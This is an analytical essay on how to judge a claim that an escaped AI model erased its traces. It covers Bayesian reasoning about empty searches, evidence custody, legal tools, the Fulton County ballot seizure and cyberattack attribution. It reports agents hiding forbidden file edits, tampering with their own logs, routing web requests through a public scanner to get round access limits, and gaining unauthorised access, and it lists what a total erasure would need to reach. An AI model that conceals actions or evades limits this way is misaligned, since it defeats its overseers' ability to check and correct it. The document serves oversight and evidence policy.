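If investigators check the company's logs, outgoing traffic and chip locations and find no sign that the model left, the officials who announced the escape can reply that the system deleted the evidence. They can give the same reply if a search of the backups also finds nothing. Philosophers call a claim unfalsifiable when no possible observation would count against it.

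An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. Human intruders often delete logs, and AI systems have sometimes hidden what they did.

### Documented concealment

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that early versions occasionally took actions they seemed to know were forbidden and then tried to hide them. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, this happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In one case, the model edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

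Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed six incidents in which its internal models hid errors, invented information or tried to get around restrictions.

Agents can also tamper with records stored within their reach. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents, each a model combined with the software around it. When asked to delete their own records, nine did so at least once in ten trials, and the tenth refused every time. In another test, the agents saw only a numerical score and did not know that shorter records would raise it, yet all ten tampered at least once. Concealment may also become harder to catch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that help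 people monitor these systems are weakening.

No AI in these cases came close to erasing all its traces. David Rein of METR writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence. Rein had earlier looked for weaknesses inside Anthropic for a METR study, which concluded that models could already operate small rogue deployments within AI companies, but Rein found them "comically bad" at some parts of the process, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

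In the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to edit their main transcripts but seem to have failed. Some also tried to trigger a container reset to wipe their latest activity. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents' posts on the message board would have survived the reset.

A perfect erasure would never appear in a list of known cases, so the list can show only that imperfect attempts are much easier to find than the claim of total erasure would suggest.

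### What an empty search is worth

Imagine 1,000 announcements like the officials', of which 200 are true. Before anyone looks at the records, the probability of an escape is therefore 20%. Assume that a real escape leaves a trace in independent records 95% of the time, and that no traces appear without an escape. Of the 200 real escapes, 190 leave a trace and 10 do not. The 800 false announcements leave none. If a search finds nothing, the case is one of 810, of which only 10 are real:

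```
                        0.20 × 0.05
P(escape | no trace) = --------------------------- = about 1.2%
                        0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1
```

Now suppose the officials say that the AI erases everything. All 200 real escapes then leave no trace, so an empty search does not separate them from the 800 false announcements:

```
                        0.20 × 1
P(escape | no trace) = --------------------------- = 20%
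                        0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1
```

By saying the AI erased its traces, the officials keep an empty search from counting against their claim, but they don't make the claim more likely. Finding nothing would raise the probability of an escape only if an empty search were more likely after an escape than without one, which is never the case under these assumptions. Citing the lack of evidence as proof of the AI's skill is therefore a mistake.

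The two calculations differ only in the share of real escapes assumed to leave no trace. The officials have changed it from 5% to 100%, and they need a reason that does not depend on the search finding nothing. Tests in which the same model removed its traces from other organisations' systems would be a good reason. If such tests supported a figure of 50%, an empty search would lower the probability of an escape to about 11%.

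The company also has to justify its estimate of a 95% chance of finding a trace. That figure is far too optimistic if thieves took a small compressed copy slowly, or if the investigators searched only the company's own logs. Delay also lowers the chance. Fortuna (2026), in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, warns that in many deployments the relevant data expire after 7 to 30 days. A search that begins two months after the event may therefore find nothing even if the model escaped.

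### What a total erasure would have to reach

An AI that wanted to leave no trace would have to deal with copies outside the company as well as the company's own log. If the model's weights now run on rented machines, the list could look like this:

| Record | Holder | What erasing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | AI company | Control of the logging server |
| Signed checkpoints | Outside witnesses | A break-in at each witness |
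| Traffic samples | Internet providers at both ends | Access to several networks |
| Rental and payment | Cloud provider and bank | Access to both billing systems |
| Logins and uploads | Any victim | Control of its servers and offline backups |
| Copies of web pages and requests | Archives and scanning services | Knowing that the copies exist |
| Electricity use | Utility company | Altered meter readings |

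Erasing an old entry from a witnessed log would also break the next consistency proof or leave a gap in the sequence numbers.

Internet providers often record about one in every thousand packets (small units of data) they carry. Sending a 10 GB copy of the weights takes nearly 7 million packets, so about 6,700 would probably appear in the provider's sample. The sample shows where the packets went, but not what they contained. Electricity use is a cruder check. Two servers that can hold a terabyte of weights draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, which would stand out on a small office's meter but would be only 0.02% of the total in a 100-megawatt data centre.

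Each additional independent holder makes a total erasure less likely. Suppose that after a real escape, any one holder has an even chance of showing nothing, either because the AI erased the entry or because the holder never made one. Starting again from 20%, the probabilities are:

| Holders searched | Chance that all show nothing after a real escape | Probability of an escape if all show nothing |
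|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.8% |

These figures are valid only if the holders are independent. If one stolen password opens three of the systems, or three companies keep their records with the same cloud provider, the three should count as one.

### Traces that outsiders found

Outside researchers have already reconstructed a good deal of agent activity without help from the company involved. In September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined a public service that opens web links and publishes a report on each one. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents and linked at least some of them to agents previously attributed to OpenAI. The activity went back to at least March 6, two months before the earliest incident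 then known.

The agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent had the service open a page containing the agent's own program. The program fetched data from another website and copied them into something the service recorded, such as the page's title. The agent then read the data in the service's public report, so it could not collect them without creating a record on someone else's computer.

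Majid and colleagues at the firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours on the case and used only public data. A web archive had kept copies of requests for hidden configuration files on a climate-data site. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the firm identified 55 targeted sites.

Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the firm could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. The targets could know more than the firm. A week earlier, Kovacs (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* Australia's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information.

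Victims may also hold evidence that agents leave behind by accident. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents left encryption keys, which later made the intrusion easier to unravel. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute says that on July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test. The institute then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

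These cases show that an agent working through other people's services leaves evidence in places it does not control. Someone detected all of them, so they cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

### Deleted, falsified or never recorded

"The AI erased its traces" can mean that it deleted a log entry, that it caused a false entry when the event happened, or that nobody recorded the event. Officials often treat these as the same, although investigators need different evidence for each.

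Deletion normally leaves a gap in a well-built log. A gap is evidence, but its weight depends on how often gaps occur for ordinary reasons. Suppose the probability of an escape is 20% before the log is checked, faults cause gaps in 10% of comparable periods, and an escaped AI would leave a gap 50% of the time. Finding a gap then raises the probability of an escape to about 56%. Container resets made gaps common in the Hugging Face transcripts, so a gap there was weak evidence of concealment.

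A gap in the record also does not show who made it. In June 2026, AI agents filled a dormant German wiki with thousands of messages, and a human moderator began deleting the pages as spam. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agents noticed the moderator was working in alphabetical order and tried to preserve the pages by making backup copies whose names began with ZZZ.

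Motive is just as easy to get wrong. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) notes that agents in the Australian case created an email inbox that deleted itself after 48 hours. Despite the headline, Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents were covering their tracks deliberately. The inbox might equally have been a convenient way to receive a registration email.

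False entries, like those in some of the Hugging Face transcripts, leave no gap in the log, so investigators need another record of the same event. If officials say that an AI falsified its log, they should be able to identify the entry they think is false and a record that contradicts it.

When an event was not recorded, the relevant evidence is how much of the system's activity the logs covered. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which they estimated, as one of their main questions, what fraction of the agents' work the company monitored. Fortuna says that many companies log only that an agent finished a task, not the steps it took. An AI needs no skill at concealment to go unnoticed in such a system.

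*The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the Hugging Face attack, proposes that the component that runs an agent's commands should sign each record with a key the agent cannot reach, and that a reset should never delete history. These changes would help with deletion and false entries, but not with an action that bypassed the component.

### The claim that people forged the records

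The same reasoning applies when someone claims that the company or the state forged the records. Suppose critics think there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding an escape, and the company hands over clean logs. If it could have cleaned them perfectly, the critics' estimate should stay at 20%. METR saw no sign of redaction in OpenAI's transcripts, which is some evidence against clumsy editing but weak evidence against careful editing by the party that supplied the files.

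Critics therefore have a good case when one party controls every record, but their case weakens as records held by outsiders match that party's. Critics who answer that the company also forged the internet provider's traffic samples and the victim's logs should have to explain how it got into those systems, just as the officials who say that the AI erases everything should have to explain how the AI did.

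A forged record of an escape is harder to maintain than a log that shows no escape. If officials invent an entry showing that 10 GB went to a server abroad, the internet provider's traffic samples should contain matching packets, and the server's owner should have received the files. Witnessed checkpoints would expose a backdated entry, but only the provider's and server owner's records could expose a false entry written at the time. When a claim is made against a government, all the record holders it can compel should count as a single holder.

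Forging records is also different from keeping quiet. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the agents on the German wiki for weeks but kept the matter to itself, and that some people at the company had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Willison found a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was already on dozens of public websites. That is a good reason to think a cover-up would fail, but a weaker reason to think nobody attempted one, since people who hide something may not know how many copies exist. No one accused OpenAI of altering the wiki pages, and outside researchers could read them without its permission.

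### Questions for claimants

Legislators or judges can put the same questions to officials who say that an AI erased its traces and to critics who say that people forged them:

- **What would you expect to find if you were wrong?** A claimant who cannot name anything is asking for trust, and no technical record will help decide the matter.
- **Which records lay beyond the system's reach, or the alleged forger's?** The answer should name the holders and say who has contacted them.
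- **Did you predict the missing evidence before the search?** Claimants can write down in advance which traces they expect to find and which they expect to be gone. If the list is sensitive, they can publish its hash and reveal the list later.
- **Do you mean that someone deleted an entry, falsified it or never recorded the event?** Each answer calls for a different check.
- **What shows that the system or the forger could have done this?** Relevant evidence includes tests of the same model, or signs of a break-in at the organisations that hold the other copies.
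- **When will the remaining records expire?** If an internet provider deletes its traffic samples after 30 days, someone has to ask it to keep them before the argument about the other questions is over.

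## Who holds the records, and how a government can take or close them

A request to keep records has to go to their custodian, whoever physically or legally controls them. A dispute over an escaped model would involve several custodians, most of whom would benefit from a particular version of events.

| Custodian | What it holds today | Version it may prefer | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
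| AI developer | Transcripts, access logs, settings, weights | Nothing escaped | Courts and regulators where it operates |
| Cloud provider | Network, storage and billing records | Its own security held | Courts in its home country |
| Chipmaker | Key certificates, expected measurements, some chip locations | Its chips are trustworthy | Its home government, including export regulators |
| Outside evaluator | Notes, analyses, sometimes transcripts | The risk is real, but the developer cooperated | Courts |
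| Regulator | Incident reports | The danger justifies its powers, and it missed no warning | Legislature, courts, head of government |
| Court | Exhibits and sealed filings | None in particular | Higher courts |
| Foreign or international body | Its own test results and reports | Whatever helps its member governments | Those governments |

The developer has the fullest records and the clearest motive to deny an escape. A cloud provider's records are a useful check on the developer's, but the provider would rather not lose a large customer. Moving the provider's records abroad may not protect them from the US government, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even if the servers are in another country.

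An evaluator such as METR has mixed incentives, because alarming findings attract attention and funding but it depends on developers for access. A confidentiality agreement limits what it can volunteer, though usually not what a court can order it to produce. Courts have the least at stake but normally see only what the parties bring them. No international body is known to hold an AI company's logs. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so American investigators would have to request the records of its tests through official channels.

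### What companies must record and report

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. None of these articles requires the logs to be tamper-evident.

These duties also do not apply yet. In July 2026, legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or policing. For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The timeline lists late technical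 standards as one reason for the delay. An internal security test of a general-purpose model would probably belong to neither group, so the logging articles would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack even if they had been in force.

Duties to report incidents are further along:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most serious disruptions | August 2, 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 |
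| AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025; fines possible a year later |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

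Article 73 has little effect for now because the rules that define high-risk systems are among those the EU postponed. Once it takes effect, it will also protect evidence, because a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

Article 55 is more relevant to an escaped model. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

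California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore conclude that it doesn't have to report the theft of its weights to the state if nobody was hurt.

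The public will not normally see these reports. EU authorities must protect confidential information, and California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries, and New York's new office is also due to report annually. California doesn't require developers to log what their agents do, so its emergency office may receive a report with no record to check it against.

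### The legal tools

Governments can do quite different things to a record, and in the United States each has its own procedure. The main tools are:

| Tool | Who issues it | Effect on the record | When the holder can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | Judge, or an investigator by letter | Keeps it where it is | Before or after |
| Subpoena | Prosecutor, agency, court or lawyer | Copies it, as a rule | Before complying |
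| Search warrant | Judge | Removes or copies it | Usually afterwards |
| Gag order | Judge, or the FBI in some cases | Silences the holder | Usually afterwards |
| Classification | Executive branch | Hides it | Rarely |
| State secrets privilege | Head of a department, if a judge agrees | Hides it from a lawsuit | During the lawsuit |

**Preservation** is the mildest tool and the most urgent, since many logs expire within weeks. Without a judge's approval, federal investigators can require a communications or cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. In a lawsuit, a judge can order more. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to erase. Preservation therefore reduces users' privacy even if nobody reads the records.

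A subpoena requires its recipient to provide records or testimony, but the recipient can ask a judge to quash it before handing anything over. A company that complies normally keeps its originals and knows exactly what it has provided.

**A search warrant** gives the holder no advance warning. A judge approves it after hearing only from the investigators, who must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. Agents may take computers or copy the data, then examine them later. They must leave an inventory, but a list of 40 drives doesn't show whether the data on them later changes.

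**A gag order** stops the holder of a record from talking but leaves the record unchanged. A judge can forbid a cloud provider to tell a customer that the government has demanded their data. The FBI can attach a similar ban to a national security letter, a demand for certain basic records that doesn't need a judge's approval. So an AI company might not know that the government has copies of its traffic records.

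**Classification** restricts who may see information on national security grounds. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. A company's own logs do not normally qualify, but the government's analysis of them would, and so might work the company did under a defence contract. The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can hardly enforce that rule, because they would need to see the information to know whether officials had broken it.

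**The state secrets privilege** lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and three widows sued. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report, and the court upheld the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained the declassified report in 2000 and found that it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force could have meant to protect details of the aircraft itself. A government could make the same argument about the technical report on an AI incident, perhaps with good reason if the report described a working attack method.

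### Getting a digital record admitted

A record that survives all this must still meet a court's rules of evidence. In US federal courts, the party presenting it must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to do this for a copied file with a written certificate, which typically confirms that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side must get advance notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

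The second hurdle is hearsay, the rule against using statements made outside court to prove that their contents are true. The rule has an exception for records that a company's staff made at the time as a regular practice, unless the circumstances suggest that the records are untrustworthy. A log entry that a machine generated without human input is often not hearsay, because the rule covers statements by people. By that reasoning, an agent's written account of its own actions might not be hearsay either, but a judge would still have to decide whether the account was reliable enough to be useful.

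Courts normally admit a duplicate on the same terms as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Gaps in the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when, usually reduce the weight of the evidence but don't exclude it. A court can therefore admit a record without a tamper-evident log, but having one gives the party presenting the record a better answer if the other side alleges tampering.

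### The Fulton County seizure

In January 2026, the US government took sole control of the original records at the centre of a dispute over the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. President Trump has long claimed that fraud there cost him the state. Three counts of the ballots, one by hand, confirmed Joe Biden's win.

Two civil cases over the records were already under way. Georgia's State Election Board, whose majority is aligned with Trump, had subpoenaed them in November 2024. On December 22, 2025, Judge Robert McBurney ruled that the county must comply but that the board must pay the costs, which the county put at about $400,000. The Justice Department had filed its own civil suit on December 11.

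A criminal investigation then overtook both cases. It began on January 5, when Kurt Olsen, Trump's Director of Election Security and Integrity, referred the matter to the FBI, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2026). Olsen had helped Trump try to overturn the 2020 result, according to WYSU's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026). On January 28, a magistrate judge signed a search warrant and FBI agents removed the records. The court reported over 600 boxes, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Read the annotated FBI affidavit used to seize Fulton ballots* (2026) reported more than 650. The warrant covered ballots, digital images of ballots, voter rolls and the paper tapes on which counting machines print their totals.

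On February 9, McBurney put the board's case on hold and dismissed another lawsuit seeking access to the ballots. The records had been in Fulton County until recently, McBurney wrote, but "now, however, they are somewhere else. Where exactly the court cannot say." The FBI also declined to tell The Atlanta Journal-Constitution where they were. McBurney said the court could no longer set rules for handling and copying the records, and could only hope that the FBI and the Justice Department would take care of them.

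Fulton County asked a federal court to order the return of the seized records. Its *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) called them the "original—and only—copy" and requested detailed documentation of their custody. During mediation, the Justice Department agreed to give the county a digital copy.

On May 6, Judge J.P. Boulee refused to order the return. He found the FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the warrant, "defective in some respects". For example, it stated that the county had reported 511,343 ballots in a recount one day and 527,925 the next, without explaining that the first figure was an interim count. But to win, the county had to show "callous disregard" for its constitutional rights, a standard that few targets of a search warrant meet. Boulee noted that the affidavit had included contrary information at least 20 times, and that the county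 did not accuse the agent who wrote it of lying. The county could not question the agent because the Justice Department refused to allow it and the court quashed the county's subpoena.

Boulee weighed the digital copy heavily against the county. Boulee reasoned that the county could already use it to answer attacks on the 2020 election and respond to at least some requests from the public, and could ask the government for better copies of any unreadable pages. The county spent one sentence of its motion on the chain of custody, and Boulee rejected that argument partly because the FBI was itself investigating custody problems from 2020.

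The county had also weakened its case. In June 2024, the clerk who held the records had asked for permission to destroy them, and during the search the county's elections director said the FBI could "make paper airplanes" out of them. The county offered no evidence that anyone had altered or misused the records since the seizure. Boulee left the county one way to renew its claim, writing that it might be able to show callous disregard if the government kept the records for a long time without bringing charges.

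The county did better against a subpoena. *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County in Georgia* (Brumback, 2026) reports that in April the department demanded the names and contact details of people who had worked on the 2020 election. The county objected, and a judge quashed the subpoena in July. Prosecutors are appealing, according to Law360's *Feds Turn To 11th Circ. In Battle For Ga. Election Workers' Info*. The two requests differed in other ways, but the subpoena let the county argue while it still had the information.

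The board's case resumed later in the year under another judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe. On November 24, Ellerbe ordered the county to give the board an unredacted digital copy of the seized records by 5 p.m. the next day. The county appealed, warning of a threat to the secret ballot (Groves, *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*, 2026). Ellerbe then halted the order while the appeal is pending (ABC News, *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records*, 2026). Ellerbe gave no explanation in the one-page decision, according to an NBC report relayed by Raw Story (*Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp*, 2026).

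If the order takes effect, the board will presumably receive a copy of the scans that the FBI made. Neither the board nor the county could then compare the scans with the paper ballots unless the FBI let them.

### What a commitment would have changed

Hashes already play a small part in the Fulton case. A member of the State Election Board told the FBI that hash files for the ballot images were missing, and called this a red flag that someone had manipulated the data. The county pointed out that the witness had no previous experience with such files. At least one image also had a modification date of January 11, 2024, but the county's expert replied that state officials might simply have renamed the file.

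If the county had published a hash of every ballot image in December 2020, anyone with the images could have determined whether they had since been altered. A matching hash would have shown that an image was the same even if its file name or date had changed, because the hash depends only on the file's contents. Without the hash files, the easiest way to check is gone, but their absence does not show that anyone changed the images.

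Hash commitments would have been less useful for the paper ballots. Two scans of the same ballot differ slightly and so have different hashes, which means the county could not have checked the FBI's scans by comparing hashes. AI logs are easier to protect because every exact copy of a transcript has the same hash. The government could also seize the logs by copying the disks on site, leaving the originals with the company. If it instead took the only servers that held them, the company might have nothing left to answer an accusation with.

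If the FBI took a company's logging servers, outside witnesses could still use the last root they held to detect any later change to the entries it covered. Neither the company nor the government could withdraw that root, because too many people would have it. A gag order could stop the company from publishing its next checkpoint, but the witnesses would notice the missed deadline.

But no commitment can force a government to open the record. If officials classify the transcripts or invoke the state secrets privilege, outsiders can prove only that a log with that root existed. The officials could not replace the log with another version, but they could still describe it selectively to legislators.

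### Keeping the contents available

A company has to prepare for this before an incident, and every way of doing so creates new risks to the data.

The simplest precaution is to store copies in several countries, so that no one government can take them all. The custodians have to be legally separate as well as far apart, because an American company's foreign subsidiary may still have to obey a US order. Complete copies of such sensitive records are also dangerous, and sending them abroad may breach data protection law. If each of five sites has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the chance that at least one copy leaks is almost 10%:

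```
1 - 0.98^5 = about 0.096
```

Foreign governments could also compel custodians on their territory to hand over logs, so a company that kept its logs abroad to protect them from the US government might expose them to the Chinese or French government.

Encrypting the copies and splitting the key among custodians reduces this danger. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets one point on the line:

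```
secret key:  42
line:        y = 42 + 17x
shares:      (1, 59)   (2, 76)   (3, 93)
```

Any two custodians can draw the line and read off 42, but one alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes this hold exactly. With a curve that takes three points to determine, three custodians are needed, and so on.

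With n custodians, of whom k must cooperate, a government that controls g of them can neither open the log alone nor block others from opening it if:

```
g < k   and   g <= n - k
```

With five custodians and a threshold of three, the scheme tolerates government control of up to two. If each custodian again has an independent 2% chance of a break-in, the chance that thieves get three shares in a year is less than 1 in 10,000. The main security drawback is that the log becomes unreadable if three custodians lose their shares. Customers' privacy depends on at least three custodians refusing improper requests. The published root is still necessary, because otherwise the company could encrypt a false log and nobody would know until the custodians opened it.

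Automatic release goes further: the company distributes encrypted copies widely, and a service publishes the key unless someone cancels the release every month. A government could not suppress the log just by silencing the company, but it might order the company to keep cancelling. An illness, a software fault or an attacker who blocked the cancellation could also release everything against the company's wishes. This could not be undone, and it would also harm customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. For AI transcripts, the risk seems too high.

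A milder version, called a warrant canary, releases only a warning. Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it when they receive one. Its absence reveals no customer data, but it also doesn't show what the order covered. American courts have not clearly decided whether the government can make a company keep publishing the statement once it is false.

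Independent reviewers with security clearance could read the log without anyone publishing it. This would add few copies, but each reviewer could leak the log, and customers would have to accept strangers reading their conversations. The greater weakness is that a government could choose sympathetic reviewers or withdraw a critic's clearance during the review, because American courts largely leave clearance decisions to the executive branch. Legislators could make this harder by having courts and both main parties appoint the reviewers for fixed terms before any incident.

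For an emergency decision, split keys and reviewers would probably work best together. The custodians would open only the records from the disputed period, and the reviewers would publish a hash of those records with their findings and any dissent.

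## Cyberattack attribution and evidence the public cannot see

Reviewers with security clearance could tell the public their conclusions about an alleged escape, but most people would still have to judge the claim without seeing the evidence. Governments already ask for this kind of trust when they blame other states for cyberattacks. The US government first did so publicly in May 2014, when it charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking American companies. Dozens of accusations have followed, and the disputes over them show how people react to secret evidence.

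### Machine, person and responsible party

Attributing a cyberattack can mean identifying the machine that launched it, the person who operated the machine, or the person or organisation that directed the attack (Eichensehr, 2020, *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*).

Finding the machine used in an attack is largely a technical problem. Investigators compare internet addresses, domain names and the hashes of programs left on the victim's computers. Hackers often reuse servers and code, so one attack can lead investigators to another.

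Clues to the person behind an attack are more circumstantial, such as the hours when the hackers were active and the language settings on their computers, both of which are easy to fake. In 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed an attack on the French television station TV5Monde and posted Islamic State propaganda on its accounts, but investigators later blamed Russia. According to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, almost all successful attributions have depended on the attackers' security mistakes.

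Even if investigators identify the hacker, they may not know who gave the order. The best evidence of that is often an intercepted message, an informant or secret access to the attacker's own network. An agency that reveals such a source may lose it, so agencies tend to publish a conclusion with a level of confidence. The US guidelines define high confidence as "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative", but no court checks whether the analysts have met that standard.

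A Hoover Institution paper explains that blaming a cyberattack on a particular country also strengthens the US executive's legal authority to respond, because Congress has already authorised action against attacks from certain countries and groups. An accusation that outsiders cannot check may therefore increase the accuser's powers, and announcing that an AI model has escaped might do the same for whoever announces it.

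### Sony Pictures, 2014

On November 24, 2014, data-erasing malware disabled much of Sony Pictures' network. Over the next month, a group called Guardians of Peace published films, internal documents and executives' emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and people soon suspected North Korea. It denied responsibility but praised the hackers. The group linked its actions to a film on December 8 and threatened cinemas on December 16 (Egloff, 2019, *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*). Sony cancelled the Christmas release the next day.

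The FBI blamed North Korea on December 19 and gave three reasons:

- The erasing program resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, encryption and method of deletion.
- Internet addresses written into the program had been in contact with addresses that the FBI linked to North Korea.
- The tools resembled those that hackers had used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013.

The FBI described these matches without releasing the North Korean material it used for the comparison. It said it could not share everything because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods.

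Some specialists agreed with the FBI, including a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike. Others, including Bruce Schneier, Robert Graham and Marc Rogers, publicly doubted the attribution. A common objection was that hackers copy each other's code and share hijacked servers, so a match in code or servers doesn't reliably identify a government. Two security companies promoted other theories: Norse suspected an insider, and Taia Global pointed to Russian hackers, citing a Russian hacker who claimed to have worked for the Russian state. Both companies got publicity from the dispute, and the Russian government used the lack of direct evidence to side with North Korea.

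On January 7, 2015, FBI director James Comey also said that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, which he said only North Korea used. He added that critics did not have the facts the FBI had. Later that month, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If the report was right, officials had good reason both to be confident and to keep quiet about why, but many sceptics remained unconvinced.

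In September 2018 the Justice Department published a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It linked the email and social media accounts that had sent Sony employees infected messages to accounts in Park's own name and to North Korean internet addresses. Investigators had obtained much of this evidence with ordinary search warrants for online accounts. The complaint was far more detailed than anything the FBI had said in 2014, and it makes North Korea's responsibility hard to doubt. But it is still one side's allegation, because Park has never appeared in a US court to contest it.

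The government imposed sanctions on North Korea in January 2015, more than three years before it published this evidence. An emergency decision about an AI system might also have to come long before a detailed public account.

Egloff concludes that declassifying some evidence weakened the government's case by giving critics specific points to explain away. That is probably true of what the FBI released in 2014. But the FBI gave outsiders details they could dispute without enough information to test them, so this is not a good argument against publishing evidence in general.

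### The Democratic National Committee and NotPetya

An accused party can also publish evidence for a false account. On June 14, 2016, the Democratic National Committee and CrowdStrike announced that two Russian espionage groups had broken into the committee's network. Several other security companies confirmed the finding. On June 15, Russian military intelligence created a fictitious hacker, Guccifer 2.0, who claimed sole credit for the breach and released stolen documents as proof. The documents were real, but they proved only that whoever was behind the name had access to them.

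The US government did not publicly blame Russia until October 7, partly because the Obama administration feared seeming to interfere in the election. Meanwhile, Donald Trump suggested in a presidential debate that the culprit could be Russia, China or someone weighing 400 pounds. Egloff argues that the government's silence gave the attackers more opportunity to spread their version of events. In 2018 the Justice Department charged Russian officers in a detailed indictment, but by then many people had settled on other explanations.

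Governments tried another approach after NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, and security companies found technical links to earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued coordinated statements condemning Russia. Britain's attorney general said that attributions become more certain when more states take part.

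That is true only if each state makes its own assessment. New Zealand joined the condemnation without making one, and Canada blamed actors in Russia rather than the Russian military. The five countries also share intelligence, so several may have relied on the same source. The number of signatures overstates the support if the signatories are not independent, as with witnesses to a log. The case against Russia was strong anyway, largely because the companies had found the technical links themselves.

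### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the stadium's Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and other parts resembled tools from Chinese groups.

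The strongest clue pointing to North Korea was the program's Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build a program, which Microsoft's development software adds to the file. The header exactly matched one in an earlier North Korean program. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then compared it with the rest of the file and found that the header described tools from the 1990s, but the program relied on components from a 2010 version of Microsoft's software. The attackers had evidently copied the header from the North Korean program.

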